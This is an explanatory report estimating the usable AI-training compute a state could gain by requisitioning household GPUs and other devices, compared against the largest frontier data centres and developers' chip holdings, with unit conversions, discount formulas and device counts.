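# How much computing power a state could raise from compulsory use of civilian hardware, and how it compares with frontier AI training clusters

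## What is being estimated, and in what units

A requisition is a compulsory order by the state to hand over property or its use, usually with compensation. Governments have requisitioned ships, vehicles and buildings in wartime. Computing hardware is a newer candidate for requisition. Households own gaming graphics cards, consoles, laptops and phones, most of which contain a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many small calculations at once. Developers also train large AI models on GPUs, but use far more expensive ones in data centres. In an emergency, a state short of data-centre GPUs could order its citizens to make their machines available.

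A count of chips is a poor guide to what they could do together, even though it makes the civilian pool look enormous. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Turning a count into a useful number requires some idea of how training works, a common unit, and a list of the losses that reduce the usable total.

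### How a model is trained

The models in question are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Large models have many billions of them. Training is the search for good values. For a language model, the computer takes a batch of text, has the network predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and measures the error. It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in that direction. A training run repeats this process, called an update, a very large number of times.

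In training, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token during the forward pass, and in about twice as many operations during the backward pass. A common rule of thumb is therefore six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6e22 operations (6 followed by 22 zeros).

Developers call this long first phase pretraining. Afterwards they refine the model, in large part by reinforcement learning. The model generates answers or action sequences, known as rollouts, and a person or program scores them. Further updates then make the high-scoring ones more likely. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this refinement typically takes much less computing than pretraining, but developers have since put far more computing into it. This shift matters for home hardware because the later phase suits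 scattered machines better than pretraining does, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

One chip cannot train a frontier model alone, because training would take centuries and the model would not fit in the chip's memory. To shorten training, developers usually use data parallelism, in which several full copies of the model, called replicas, train at once on different portions of the data and then synchronise so that each reflects what all of them have processed. In a conventional run, they synchronise at every update. To fit the model in memory, developers split a single replica across several chips, which must then pass intermediate results to one another many times within one update. Data centres spend heavily on special networks to carry the traffic that both methods create.

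### FLOP, precision and the H100-equivalent

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The amount of work in a computation is measured in FLOP, and the speed of hardware is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s here and FLOPS in older papers. A teraFLOP/s is 1e12 FLOP/s, a petaFLOP/s is 1e15 and an exaFLOP/s is 1e18.

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number about three. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database from a research institute that tracks computing trends, notes that formats with more bits need more storage and more processing, and that developers have been moving to lower precision. Ten billion parameters take up 40 gigabytes at 32 bits, 20 at 16, 10 at 8 and 5 at 4. Training needs several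 times as much memory again, for the gradients and their running averages. *FusionAI* (2023), a proposal for training on consumer GPUs, lists 24 gigabytes of memory for the RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card at the time.

Peak speed is the maker's figure for a chip that never has to wait. The standard reference chip is Nvidia's H100, a 2022 data-centre AI chip from the company's Hopper generation, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Its peak is 990 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. These are "dense" figures. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high for a mode that skips half the multiplications where a network contains enough zeros. Ordinary training doesn't benefit from this mode, so Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* halves the advertised figure.

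One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak speed of one H100 chip, rounded to 1e15 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. Most of the figures for frontier clusters come from Epoch AI's counts of data centres, which use the same unit but convert chips to it differently. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's 8-bit peak by the H100's 8-bit peak, and uses 16-bit figures for chips without an 8-bit mode. The two definitions agree for a chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but a chip that has an 8-bit mode and runs no faster in it counts for half as much under Epoch's (arithmetic).

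Consumer cards need extra care because their makers publish several peak speeds for the same card. *FusionAI* has two columns of speeds, which list 48.74 and 97.5 teraFLOP/s for the RTX 4080 but 82.58 in both for the larger RTX 4090. The second column therefore makes the larger card look slower. The two RTX 4080 figures probably come from different circuits on the chip. Anyone who adds up a national fleet from such lists can be wrong by a factor of two before applying any discounts.

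Real jobs never reach the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves while it runs. With that, the work done in a training run is

chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds.

Sastry and colleagues give an outside estimate of 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, along with figures of 990 teraFLOP/s per H100 and 30% utilisation. From these figures, we can calculate that 10,000 H100s would deliver 10,000 × 9.9e14 × 0.3, or about 3e18 FLOP/s, and would take about 78 days (6.7 million seconds) to perform 2e25 FLOP, while a single H100 would need over 2,100 years.

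The H100e measures only arithmetic speed, so it overstates how useful home hardware is for AI. *Report on frontier model training* observes that Nvidia's best gaming GPU offered more processing power for machine learning than the chip used to train GPT-4, at a tenth of the price. AI chips are expensive largely because of their memory and their ability to communicate with each other, though the report adds that Nvidia's near-monopoly may explain part of the price gap. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index for inference (running finished models) that accounts for memory and links between chips. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Since the two measures can differ this much among chips built for AI, they will differ more between an AI chip and a games console.

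### Owned, obtainable and useful

People discussing this subject tend to confuse three quantities. The first is the raw capacity, or total peak FLOP/s, of the civilian fleet, which is all computing devices owned by households in one state. The second is the part of that capacity the state could obtain, given that some owners would refuse or never hear of the order, and that machines are switched off or in use for much of the day. The third is usable capacity, which is the raw capacity of a dedicated data centre that would train an equally good model in the same time as the machines the state obtained.

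The first two also differ at AI companies, though by less. Epoch AI counts the computing power developers use separately from what they own, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, and Google DeepMind has no access to much of what its parent company owns.

The gap is far wider for household devices. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, describes the software behind most volunteer computing projects, in which people lend their idle machines to science. He multiplied 2 billion consumer desktops and laptops by a peak of 3 teraFLOP/s each to get 6,000 exaFLOP/s. He then reduced this figure because 5% to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and a desktop is available about 60% of the time. That leaves 180 to 360 exaFLOP/s (arithmetic), consistent with his estimate of "hundreds" of exaFLOP/s. The projects were averaging 93 petaFLOP/s from about 700,000 devices, which is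 about 1/65,000 of the 6,000 exaFLOP/s peak (arithmetic).

That last gap exists partly because few people had signed up. But the devices that were signed up delivered only about 133 gigaFLOP/s each (arithmetic), less than a twentieth of the assumed peak, even though Anderson describes them as mostly modern, high-end machines. He took the 3 teraFLOP/s figure from current models and applied it to every computer in the world, including old ones. His discounts take the estimate only from the first quantity to the second, which is still not a measure of AI training.

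### The formula

The estimate sorts the civilian fleet into device classes, such as gaming cards or phones, computes a product for each class, and adds up the results:

$$U = \sum_{d} N_d \times s_d \times F_d \times h_d \times r_d \times e_d$$

Here $N_d$ is the number of devices in class $d$, $s_d$ the share taking part, $F_d$ the peak FLOP/s of one device, $h_d$ the share of hours it is available, $r_d$ its relative utilisation, and $e_d$ the efficiency of training across many sites. Dividing by 1e15 expresses the usable capacity $U$ in H100e. Raw capacity is $N_d \times F_d$ summed over the classes, and the other four factors are the discounts.

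Relative utilisation is the device's utilisation divided by a data centre's. We divide because data centres are also counted at peak speed and also lose more than half of it in practice. If a home card reaches 20% of its peak on a job where a data-centre chip reaches 40%, the home card's peak speed should be multiplied by one half, not by 20%. A device without enough memory to hold its part of the job gets a relative utilisation of zero. The last factor, $e_d$, accounts for problems between machines, such as slow connections, interrupted work, and the extra training needed to reach the same quality when replicas exchange results less often.

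In an example with invented numbers, a million gaming cards with a peak of 1e14 FLOP/s each have a raw capacity of 100,000 H100e, which is what the leading data centres had in mid-2024 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Four assumptions that don't look especially pessimistic reduce the usable capacity to 6,250 H100e, a sixteenth of the raw figure: half the owners take part, each card is free half the time, and relative utilisation and efficiency are each one half.

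Anderson and Fedak used this method in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* to analyse about 330,000 computers that were running SETI@home, a search for alien radio signals, in February 2006. The hardware added up to 535 teraFLOP/s. They multiplied this by the share of processor time the project's program got while it ran (0.899), the share of time the machines were on (0.81), the share of time owners allowed computing (0.84), the share not promised to other projects (0.917), and one half, because the project gave every task to two machines to catch false results. Together, these five factors reduce the total to 28%, or 149.8 teraFLOP/s.

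Their paper also shows the weaknesses of such formulas. Its conclusion gives a sustained rate of 95.5 teraFLOP/s, about a third below the formula's result, and doesn't explain the difference. The authors assumed that the factors were statistically independent, which is doubtful for a requisition. People with the fastest cards probably use them for the most hours, and they have the most to lose by handing them over, so multiplying the averages may well give too high a result.

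Errors also multiply. Peak speeds are fairly well known, but the other five factors are not. If each of those five could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be off by a factor of 32 at worst, or by a bit under five if the errors are independent and partly cancel. A single figure for usable capacity would therefore be falsely precise.

### Where the question came from

An early version of the question appeared on an internet forum. Someone had noticed that Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates protein folding, was by some measures the world's most powerful supercomputer, and asked whether a similar network could train a large neural network. Most replies were sceptical, and one set out three objections.

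Training needs dense, fast connections between chips, which home internet does not provide. Sending one 16-bit copy of a 10-billion-parameter model over a line that uploads 20 megabits per second takes more than two hours (own calculation), and conventional training would require an exchange of that size at every update. Folding@home avoids this problem because each machine can run its own simulation and send the result later.

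The second problem was reliability. Training methods of the time needed nearly all the machines to be available nearly all the time, whereas home computers connect and disconnect. Machines in data centres also fail, so engineers there frequently save the state of a run in order to restart it, but they at least control the hardware.

The third objection was that a participant could damage the model by returning subtly corrupted results, perhaps without anyone noticing. Volunteer projects check results by giving the same task to two machines, which halves their capacity. Anderson reports that BOINC recovers most of that loss by only occasionally checking machines with a good record. It is unclear whether this would work under compulsion, since an owner who is forced to take part has more reason to cheat than a volunteer.

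A friend of the person who asked suggested that someone might scatter training to avoid detection if it cost 1.5 times as much as using a normal cluster, but that probably nobody would bother at five times as much. One reply estimated the ratio at about three for small models already trained over the public internet. A state in an emergency faces a different choice, because the hardware already exists and the alternative may be no additional chips at all. Even a fivefold cost would therefore not necessarily rule out scattered training.

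Researchers have since taken the idea more seriously. In 2023, *FusionAI* raised the possibility of using the "vast untapped" stock of consumer GPUs. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that nothing fundamental rules out training models on many linked gaming GPUs, either in a dedicated cluster or across a widely scattered network. They considered the scattered network technically infeasible at the time and expected both arrangements to reduce performance, though perhaps not enough to deter a motivated actor. They made these points while discussing whether rules for AI chips can exempt consumer hardware, and gave no figures for them.

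The networking objection has weakened most since then. Kryś and colleagues describe methods that cut the need for synchronisation, often by a factor of up to 500. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* judges it technically feasible to spread a single training run across dozens of distant data centres, and *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing training into parts that consumer devices can handle. As a rough indication of how much computing power consumer hardware could supply, Kryś and colleagues mention Folding@home, which passed 1e18 FLOP/s at its peak, but they warn against reading that figure as AI computing power because the workloads differ so much. They list a precise estimate of what consumer GPUs could contribute as future work.

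## Measuring the largest AI training clusters

A frontier cluster is one of the largest data centres, or groups of linked data centres, used to train leading AI models. These clusters are better documented than the civilian hardware a state could requisition, though companies rarely disclose how many chips a site holds. The fullest public count is Epoch AI's *Data centers*, which covered 99 sites in late November 2026. Epoch treats buildings as one data centre if they run specialised AI hardware, share an owner or operator and stand close together, usually within 10 km.

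The table lists the five largest operating sites in Epoch's data, plus Fairwater Wisconsin, which belongs to the same Microsoft network as Fairwater Atlanta. IT power is the electricity the computing hardware can draw at full load, excluding cooling.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | H100e | IT power | Date reached | Earlier H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | by late November 2026 | 1,112,000 (June 2026) |
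| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1 November 2026 (estimate) | 764,000 (September 2026) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 19 October 2026 (estimate) | 686,000 (March 2026) |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 30 November 2026 (estimate) | 536,000 (August 2026) |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | 769,000 | 636 MW | 14 June 2026 | 388,000 (October 2025) |
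| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | 446,000 | 369 MW | 16 April 2026 | none |

The New Carlisle data center has more power than the one in Abilene, Texas, but a fifth less computing capacity, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do less work per watt than Abilene's Nvidia chips. Ranking clusters by power therefore gives a different order from ranking them by H100 equivalents (H100e).

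Several of the newest figures include buildings that Epoch AI only assumes have started up. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch's profile of that site, relies on Oracle's statement of 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and dates the other two from the pace of earlier construction. The last step in Epoch's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* rests on a rule of thumb that a building starts work five months after its roof is finished, with some months added for unfinished equipment.

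The evidence for Prometheus is more direct, but only for part of the estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, an infrared drone video of 31 August showed heat from the roof vents of four of the six tent buildings, and about 69% of the adjacent gas plant's capacity running. These observations support an estimate of 536,000 H100e. The rise to 770,000 assumes that Meta's two gas plants had reached full operation by the end of November, as planning documents suggested.

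### How the figures are made

The researchers start from what someone can see from above. A modern AI data centre produces so much heat that most of its cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellite images show the number of units and fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model, fitted to hundreds of commercial cooling products, that converts those counts into heat removed and hence into IT power. The rest is division and multiplication:

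$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip, including overheads}} \times \frac{\text{8-bit FLOP/s per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

The overheads cover the processors, memory and network equipment around each AI chip. When the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

American data centres need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and the applications often list the generators' capacity, which provides a check on the estimates. At a Google site in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. But the model once gave Epoch 1.5 GW for Fairwater Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because Epoch had mistaken one kind of cooler for another.

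Satellite analysis matters much less when a chip count is available. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* draws on SpaceX's IPO filing, which lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW for the first part of the site. Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment, bringing the power to 239 MW, and rates the processors at 278,000 H100e, or about 2.5 H100e each (arithmetic). Two later groups of 110,000 and 220,000 processors bring the total to 1,112,000 H100e. The larger figure in the table is Epoch's later estimate.

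For the record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time, and the start date within three months. For other sites, it allows a factor of 1.5 and six months. Dividing and multiplying the Colossus 2 estimate by 1.3 gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.9 million H100e. Trackers also rank the sites differently. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, ranked New Carlisle fourth when Epoch listed it as the first site to reach 1 GW.

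Misidentifying a site's chips can distort an estimate of its computing power more than an error in its estimated electrical power. Epoch AI's revision log, *AI data centers updates*, records that on 6 November 2026 the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after Epoch changed its view of which chips were inside. The site's estimated electrical power fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

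### How fast the record grows

The largest site had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 471,000 in December 2025. Epoch fitted a trend to ten such records up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. When it varied the data at random within the likely errors, most fits fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, which works out to a doubling every five to ten months. Colossus 2, at 1,475,000 H100e, has kept to the trend since then. The rise from 100,000 took under 27 months, which works out to a doubling about every seven months.

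Electrical power has grown more slowly than computing power, since newer chips do more per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the largest site's IT power. The comparison with home hardware depends on the growth in H100e. A civilian fleet that equalled the largest site today would have only half the largest site's computing power seven months later, unless households had bought a great deal of new hardware.

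The following figures are each site's total capacity once the planned buildings are complete. Of this capacity, only what the first table lists was operating in November 2026.

| Site | Projected H100e | Projected IT power | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 4,528,000 | 2,263 MW | May 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | about 3,700,000 | 1,632 MW | early 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | February 2027 |
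| New Carlisle | 1,746,000 | 1,925 MW | March 2028 |
| Prometheus | 1,164,000 | 1,022 MW | July 2028 |

These estimates come from the site profiles, Epoch's June 2026 projection of future records and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which also lists a 1,750 MW Stargate site in New Mexico for 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that nine more buildings will start up together in May 2028, assuming an average construction time of two years. They would add about 2,400 H100e per megawatt, twice the operating building's figure (our arithmetic), so the projection also depends on much more efficient chips being available by then.

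Projections of this kind have tended to give dates that are too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW of total power, including cooling, in February 2026 and Abilene to do so in July. The dates calculated from Epoch's later estimates are June and November. Epoch's forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026 was close, but in October 2026 it cut its projection for a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

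### One site, linked sites, one developer, the world

A single site is the right comparison for the most demanding job, a training run in which all the chips synchronise at every update. The comparison is rough because the largest data centre may not be the largest training cluster. An owner can divide a site among customers or use much of it to run finished models, and three companies share Colossus 2. A state that matched the site's capacity would probably have more computing power than the largest training run there uses.

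Companies can also join several sites by fibre. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists the Atlanta site and its Wisconsin counterpart under one project, Microsoft's AI Wide Area Network. Adding the two sites' capacities gives 1,215,000 H100e, still less than Colossus 2. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes the network as a way to operate regional campuses as one distributed supercomputer. This is what Microsoft intends, and it doesn't establish that anyone has trained a leading model across both sites. Epoch considers such arrangements uncommon, and in June 2026 it knew only of demonstrations below frontier scale.

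Linked campuses are the closest existing counterpart to a scattered civilian fleet, so they are the fairest basis for estimating how much capacity is lost to distance. But they consist of a few enormous sites with expensive connections, while a requisition would collect millions of tiny ones. The boundary of a "site" can also be arbitrary. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100e at a campus 20 km from Abilene. Epoch counts it separately, though for some purposes a short fibre link could make the two a single cluster.

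For a whole research programme, the relevant quantity is all the computing power one developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for December 2025, with 90% intervals:

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
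| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI was using 3.7 times the capacity of the largest single site at the time (our calculation), and its total had grown about 17-fold in two years. Roughly half of its 2025 capacity served users. The other half went to research and training, and Epoch's work on 2024 suggests that experiments use more of that half than final training runs do. A laboratory can run many small experiments separately on scattered hardware, so a civilian fleet that could never train a frontier model might still replace part of a developer's research capacity.

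This report uses the world's stock of AI chips to calculate national shares and to judge whether a requisition would noticeably change what a country has. Epoch estimates that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. The total for late 2026 can be roughly estimated from the 99 sites in Epoch's database, which have 15.7 GW of IT power and, by Epoch's estimate, 46% of the world's capacity. That implies about 34 GW worldwide, or 27 to 41 million H100e at 800 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt, which is about the range for the American sites in the first table. Epoch's 90% interval for the 46% share is 30% to 79%, so the true total could lie well outside 27 to 41 million.

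Epoch AI breaks down the stock by company, not by country, so its data can only put a bound on national shares. In a summary of its findings, it estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025. If that share applies to the 20.2 million, the five American companies had about 14.3 million H100e and everyone else had 5.9 million. Chinese owners must have had well under 5.9 million, since other American companies such as SpaceXAI account for part of the remainder. These figures are based on who owns the chips, and American companies keep some of theirs abroad, where the US government would find it harder to take over the data centres themselves.

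### The largest training runs

The largest training run in Epoch's summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, which works out to 25 times the estimate for GPT-4. The summary still lists New Carlisle as the largest data centre, so this part probably dates from before June 2026 and may miss later runs. There may be no estimates for the closed models of 2026, whose developers keep such details private.

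The growth trend and the available hardware suggest how much computing those models could have used. Epoch finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run using all of Colossus 2 at 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision would perform about 4.4e20 FLOP/s, matching Grok 4's total in about 13 days and reaching 3.8e27 FLOP in 100 days (own calculation). Training at 8-bit precision could nearly double that total. These figures are upper limits, since a developer seldom gives a whole site to one run for that long.

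### China's largest sites

The Chinese data centres that Epoch AI has found are far smaller. The best documented is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch's *Huawei Horinger*, the site had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026, with 170 MW of IT power. To judge which buildings were running, Epoch looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images. It expects the site to have 104,000 H100e in December 2026 and 141,000 in February 2028.

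In a November 2026 report, Epoch's Ben Cottier put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2. That fits the older figure of 1,112,000 for Colossus 2; using 1,475,000 instead gives 5.5% (arithmetic). Horinger's Huawei Ascend chips need about two and a half times as much power per H100e as the chips at Colossus 2 (arithmetic).

Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei is probably larger than Horinger, with about 130,000 H100e since January 2026 in Epoch's June data. Huawei's site at Wuhu, which uses both Ascend chips and Nvidia's H20, has 53,000, and a site run by Envision at Ulanqab has 48,000. Adding Horinger to these three gives about 312,000 H100e, or a fifth of Colossus 2. Epoch's coverage is concentrated in the United States and could easily have missed a large Chinese site, so this total is better read as a minimum for China.

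DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, may build a much larger one at Ulanqab. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report that the company plans a site of roughly 1 GW there, with partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. If all of that power went to computing hardware as efficient as Horinger's, the site would have about 480,000 H100e (this report's calculation), less than Prometheus had in August 2026.

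## Counting civilian devices and their raw computing power

Estimates of the raw computing power of civilian devices focus mostly on graphics cards, which account for a large part of the total and have by far the best records. The estimates for consoles, Apple computers, phones and cars rely on assumed round numbers, so their ranges are wide.

### From advertised speed to dense 16-bit speed

The product page Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second, for the company's top gaming card. An H100 reaches 990 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, so a buyer could easily conclude that one gaming card beats three H100s. In fact it takes almost five of these cards to match one H100, because the advertised figure counts a different kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's architecture paper for the RTX 50 series lists the card's speed in every format, which makes it possible to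 work back from 3,352 in four steps:

1. The advertised figure assumes the sparse mode, in which the chip skips half the multiplications. Without it, the card performs 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations per second.
2. Moving from 4-bit to 8-bit numbers halves this to 838.
3. Moving from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers halves it again, to 419.
4. The last halving comes from the way the card adds up results. Multiplying two grids of numbers means summing thousands of small products, and a running total with only 16 bits would round many of them away. Training therefore usually keeps the total in 32 bits, which brings the card down to 209.5 teraFLOP/s.

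The H100's 990 teraFLOP/s assumes 32-bit totals, so the comparable figure for an RTX 5090 is 209.5 teraFLOP/s, or 0.21 H100e. The RTX 5090's advertised speed is 16 times too high for this comparison. Epoch AI's method, which compares 8-bit speeds, gives the same result if the totals also have 32 bits (419 ÷ 1,979).

Dividing the advertised figure by 16 would be wrong for cards older than the RTX 50 series. They have no 4-bit mode for decimal numbers, so the highest figure Nvidia's paper lists for them is an 8-bit one, which is only eight times their dense 16-bit speed. Comparing the highest figures therefore greatly exaggerates the newest cards' advantage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* points out that the RTX 5090 is only 27% faster than the RTX 4090 on a like-for-like basis, although its highest listed figure is two and a half times as large. The RTX 5070's highest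 figure is more than double the RTX 4070's, but its dense speed is only 6% higher (arithmetic).

| Card | Highest listed figure (trillion/s) | Dense 16-bit (teraFLOP/s) | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | 325 | 40.6 | 0.041 | 8 GB |
| RTX 3080 | 476 | 59.5 | 0.060 | 10 GB |
| RTX 3090 | 569 | 71.2 | 0.071 | 24 GB |
| RTX 4070 | 466 | 58.3 | 0.058 | 12 GB |
| RTX 4080 | 780 | 97.5 | 0.098 | 16 GB |
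| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 165.2 | 0.165 | 24 GB |
| RTX 5070 | 988 | 61.7 | 0.062 | 12 GB |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 1,406 | 87.9 | 0.088 | 16 GB |
| RTX 5080 | 1,801 | 112.6 | 0.113 | 16 GB |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 209.5 | 0.210 | 32 GB |

The same paper explains why the RTX 4080 seemed faster than the RTX 4090 in *FusionAI*. *FusionAI* gives the speed of the RTX 4080's tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying grids of numbers, but gives the speed of the RTX 4090's ordinary circuits.

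Nvidia's tables omit cheaper cards, but scaling by core count gives roughly 18, 25, 30 and 38 teraFLOP/s for the RTX 3050, 3060, 4060 and 5060 (own calculation). Laptop chips need separate figures from desktop cards of the same name. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* puts the laptop RTX 5090 at 1,400 to 1,800 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second, depending on the laptop's power limit. Dividing by 16 gives 88 to 113 teraFLOP/s, about half the speed of the desktop card.

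### Counting cards from shipments

One way to count desktop graphics cards is to multiply yearly shipments by the number of years a card stays in use. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, reports shipments of 11.2 million cards in the third quarter of 2026 and 44.8 million in all of 2025 (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*).

Shipments were lower in earlier years. The firm counted 8.7 million cards in the first quarter of 2024 and 9.5 million in the second, according to TechPowerUp, and 8.1 million in the third, according to I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024). The growth rates in TechPowerUp's reports imply shipments of about 9.8 million cards in the second quarter of 2022 and 6.3 million a year later, a fall of 36%. If the known quarters are typical of their years, annual shipments from 2022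 to 2026 were about 39, 25, 35, 45 and 47 million, or 190 million in all (own calculation).

A five-year service life would mean about 190 million desktop cards in use worldwide, but how long cards last is largely guesswork. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) assumes an average of six years, with a spread of a year and a half, and calls its lifespan estimates highly speculative because they rest on anecdotes. Jon Peddie Research's forecast of cards in use rose from 119 million for 2028, in its December 2024 report, to 152 million for 2029 a year later (Peddie, 2025, *Global add-in board market*) and 193 million for 2030 by mid-2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). All three reports forecast falling yearly sales, so something other than expected sales growth must have driven the increase. By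 simple arithmetic, the latest forecast equals a little under five years of the sales it assumes.

Laptops add a good deal to this. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) counted 72.8 million GPUs of all kinds for personal computers in the third quarter of 2026. Of these, 54.9 million were integrated graphics, small GPUs built into the main processor, according to ITHome's *JPR 数据* (2026). That leaves 17.9 million separate GPUs, or 6.7 million for laptops after subtracting the 11.2 million desktop cards. Five years at that rate would be about 134 million laptop GPUs, for a world total of roughly 325 million separate GPUs (own calculation). The laptop figure is less certain than the desktop one because it extrapolates from one quarter and from a small difference between large numbers.

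Counting shipments tends to overstate what households own. According to another TechPowerUp report, these cards also go into workstations, servers, scientific instruments and cryptocurrency mining farms. Some sit unsold in warehouses for months. But a five-year cut-off also leaves out many old cards that people still use for gaming. Leaving them out affects the number of cards more than the total computing power, because old cards are slow.

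### Counting cards from the Steam survey

The other method multiplies the population by the share who own a gaming card, and then by each model's share of those cards. The model shares come from Valve's monthly survey of users' hardware on Steam, the dominant online shop for PC games. The Geek's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam* gives the shares for November 2026. The most common card was the RTX 5070 at 3.91%, followed by the RTX 3060 (3.74%), the laptop RTX 4060 (3.61%), the desktop RTX 4060 (3.44%), the RTX 3050 (3.26%) and the RTX 5060 (3.20%). The GTX 1650, a cheap card from 2019 without tensor cores, was still more common than the RTX 5080, at 2.41% against 1.84%.

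ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) lists the RTX 5070 at 3.68% in the same survey. The higher figure, 3.91%, is probably a share of Windows machines, and the lower one a share of all machines. Windows machines make up 93.57% of the total, and 3.91% of that is 3.66%, close to the reported 3.68%. The difference hardly affects the estimate, but the two bases are easy to confuse.

The survey's larger problems come from its sample. It is voluntary and covers people who play PC games, whose cards are probably faster than those of other owners. Its results also depend on who happens to answer. In one month, Valve recorded a rise of 2.30 percentage points for the RTX 5070, to 5.86%, which is too fast for purchases to explain. People often suspect that such jumps come from changes in the number of Chinese-language users, but Schroth (2026), in *November Steam Survey*, ruled this out as the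 reason the RTX 5070 led in November after tying with the RTX 3060 in October.

A card can only work on the part of a model that fits in its memory, but memory is harder to estimate than speed. According to TweakTown's *More PC gamers are using GPUs with 16GB of VRAM than 8GB* (2026), cards with 16 GB had overtaken cards with 8 GB in July, by 25.9% to 25.3%, partly because the Steam survey had become better at recognising AMD's Radeon cards. By November the order had reversed, with 35.01% at 8 GB, 20.81% at 12 GB and 17.07% at 16 GB. The 16 GB share had fallen by 9.28 points in a single month. A change in how Valve measures memory is a more plausible cause than the spread of new mid-range cards, which is ITHome's explanation, because players can't have replaced nearly a tenth of their cards within a month. NewMaxx's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026) reports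 that Valve had already acknowledged in February that it had misreported the memory of some cards. Adding the 16 GB and 24 GB groups gives 19% of machines in November and 32% in October, so a fifth to a third is a fair range.

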